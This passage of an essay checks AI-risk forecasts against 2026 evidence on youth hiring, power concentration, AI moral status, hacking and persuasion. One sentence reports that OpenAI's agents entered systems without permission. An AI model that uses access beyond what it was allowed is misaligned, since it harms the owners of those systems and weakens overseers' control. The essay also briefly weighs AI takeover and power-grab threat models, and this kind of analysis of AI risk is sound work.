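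Statistics Canada's results point the other way. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent (a relative drop of 17.5 per cent) in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent (about 6 per cent) in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main reason for weak youth hiring, the second drop should be larger. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs did fall, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but the rate had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, an author of the study, suggests that firms had overhired during the pandemic.

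The studies may conflict less than they seem to. The American one measures how many people have jobs, while the French and Canadian ones measure how many start or leave them. The Canadian age group also includes teenagers, many of whom presumably work in shops and restaurants. The countries also faced different shocks, such as American tariffs and large swings in immigration in Canada. Still, different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole conflict. A study that applied one definition of exposure and one age group to all three countries would do more to resolve it than another national study.

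All three agree that AI has not yet caused broad job losses. On the four-stage scale, people are clearly using AI at work, and there are measured job losses among some young Americans that AI may have caused. In biology, by contrast, there is evidence of AI's ability but no observed harm.

### Power and moral status

AI experts in the same survey put the chance of centralisation of power at 11 per cent, almost as high as for weapons, according to MIT Sloan. But there is hardly any evidence on it comparable to an uplift trial or a count of software flaws.

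Researchers could measure some of the ways AI might concentrate power. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI would let a leader do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so researchers could track how many people a government needs to carry out, say, mass surveillance or a large police operation. They could also track who gets access to the strongest models and how long before everyone else. The public has only some of this information. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's own acceleration. There were reasonable grounds for the early restriction, and perhaps for the redactions. But both leave a small group knowing much more than everyone else about what AI can do, and nobody appears to publish a regular measure of that gap.

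The moral status of AI systems is harder still, because researchers can't count harms to AI systems without knowing whether a system can be harmed, and they have no agreed test for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that digital minds would by default have no legal protection, and that hardly anyone would take the question seriously before an intelligence explosion. A blank in this row of the table would mean that nobody knows how to fill it in, unlike the blank for biological attacks, which people have looked for and not found.

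### How the predictions have fared

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that four challenges could arrive before a helpful superintelligence. That claim is still open, because superintelligence has not arrived, but the evidence on weapons and persuasion makes it somewhat more plausible. Nothing has yet tested their ranking of human power grabs ahead of AI takeover. OpenAI's agents did enter systems without permission in 2026, but nothing suggests that they were trying to gain power. The record counts more clearly against how MacAskill and Moorhouse divided up the subject, because hacking is the first danger in the table with any counted harm, yet it has no heading of its own in their list.

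Martin puts cyberattacks and bioweapons in the near-term group, which looks right for cyberattacks. For bioweapons, it is right only if "near-term" refers to what models can do, since the attacks themselves have not happened. None of the seven cases involves drones, automated command or orbital weapons, so testing the rest of the ranking would require evidence from armies and arms makers.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. This was largely correct for governments and businesses. By autumn 2026, security agencies were warning of real attacks, and security firms were turning victims away. AI companies, however, had taken costly precautions over biology first, and specialists still consider it the worse threat. When Axios asked AI experts in July 2026 for their biggest private fear, almost all of them named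 a killer pathogen. Alexander's argument about the number of hackers has held up well, but he might have expected hacking to alarm developers first too.

*AI 2027*'s forecast of how much AI would speed up software progress is roughly consistent with METR's estimate. In early 2026, the scenario's fictional company improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and by March 2027 four times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If software accounts for half of progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, AI made software improve 2.8 times as fast (2 × 1.9 − 1). If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the figure is about 2.4. Both figures fall between the scenario's values for the two dates, but this is a loose match, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means the first figure could be anywhere from 2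 to 4.6.

*AI 2027* also has hacking and AI research advancing together, which they did. It was less accurate about persuasion, with alarming results appearing in October 2027, whereas models released in early 2026 already beat expert persuaders in text. A later milestone in the scenario is an AI that is better than any group of people at company politics, but that is a different skill, and nobody has tested it.

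The Foundation for American Innovation expected that, before superintelligence, the economy would change so fast that states might collapse. That upheaval has not begun. Employment studies find no broad displacement, while AI has probably started to speed up its own development, so the evidence leans towards Alexander's objection that companies would use AI to develop AI first. The Foundation also claimed that AI below human level could overwhelm institutions. This has some support in computer security, though the strain there is far short of state collapse. Volunteer software maintainers have more reports of flaws than they can read, and security firms had more calls in October than they could answer.

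None of the three paths Forethought describes fits well. On the silent path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough, which is roughly true of employment but clearly untrue of computer security. On the turbocharged path, large numbers of people lose their jobs and many industries grow quickly, and neither has happened. The epistemics-first path involves the most users, including people who asked a chatbot how to vote, but there is little evidence that institutions now reach different decisions. Forethought lists wider access to hacking as one way AI might change the world, but does not put it at the centre of any path. It also says that these changes would build up in parallel and that small ones would tend to come before big ones, which so far describes events better than the paths do.

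Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and this has come true in a limited form. AI outperformed world-champion debaters in written conversations with strangers while models were still failing to design useful AI evaluations. The evidence covers only text, though, where AI's lead over coached debaters came from writing much more in the same time. Altman also thought superhuman persuasion might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Nobody has measured any, and they may be unlikely as long as people have to choose to start the conversation.
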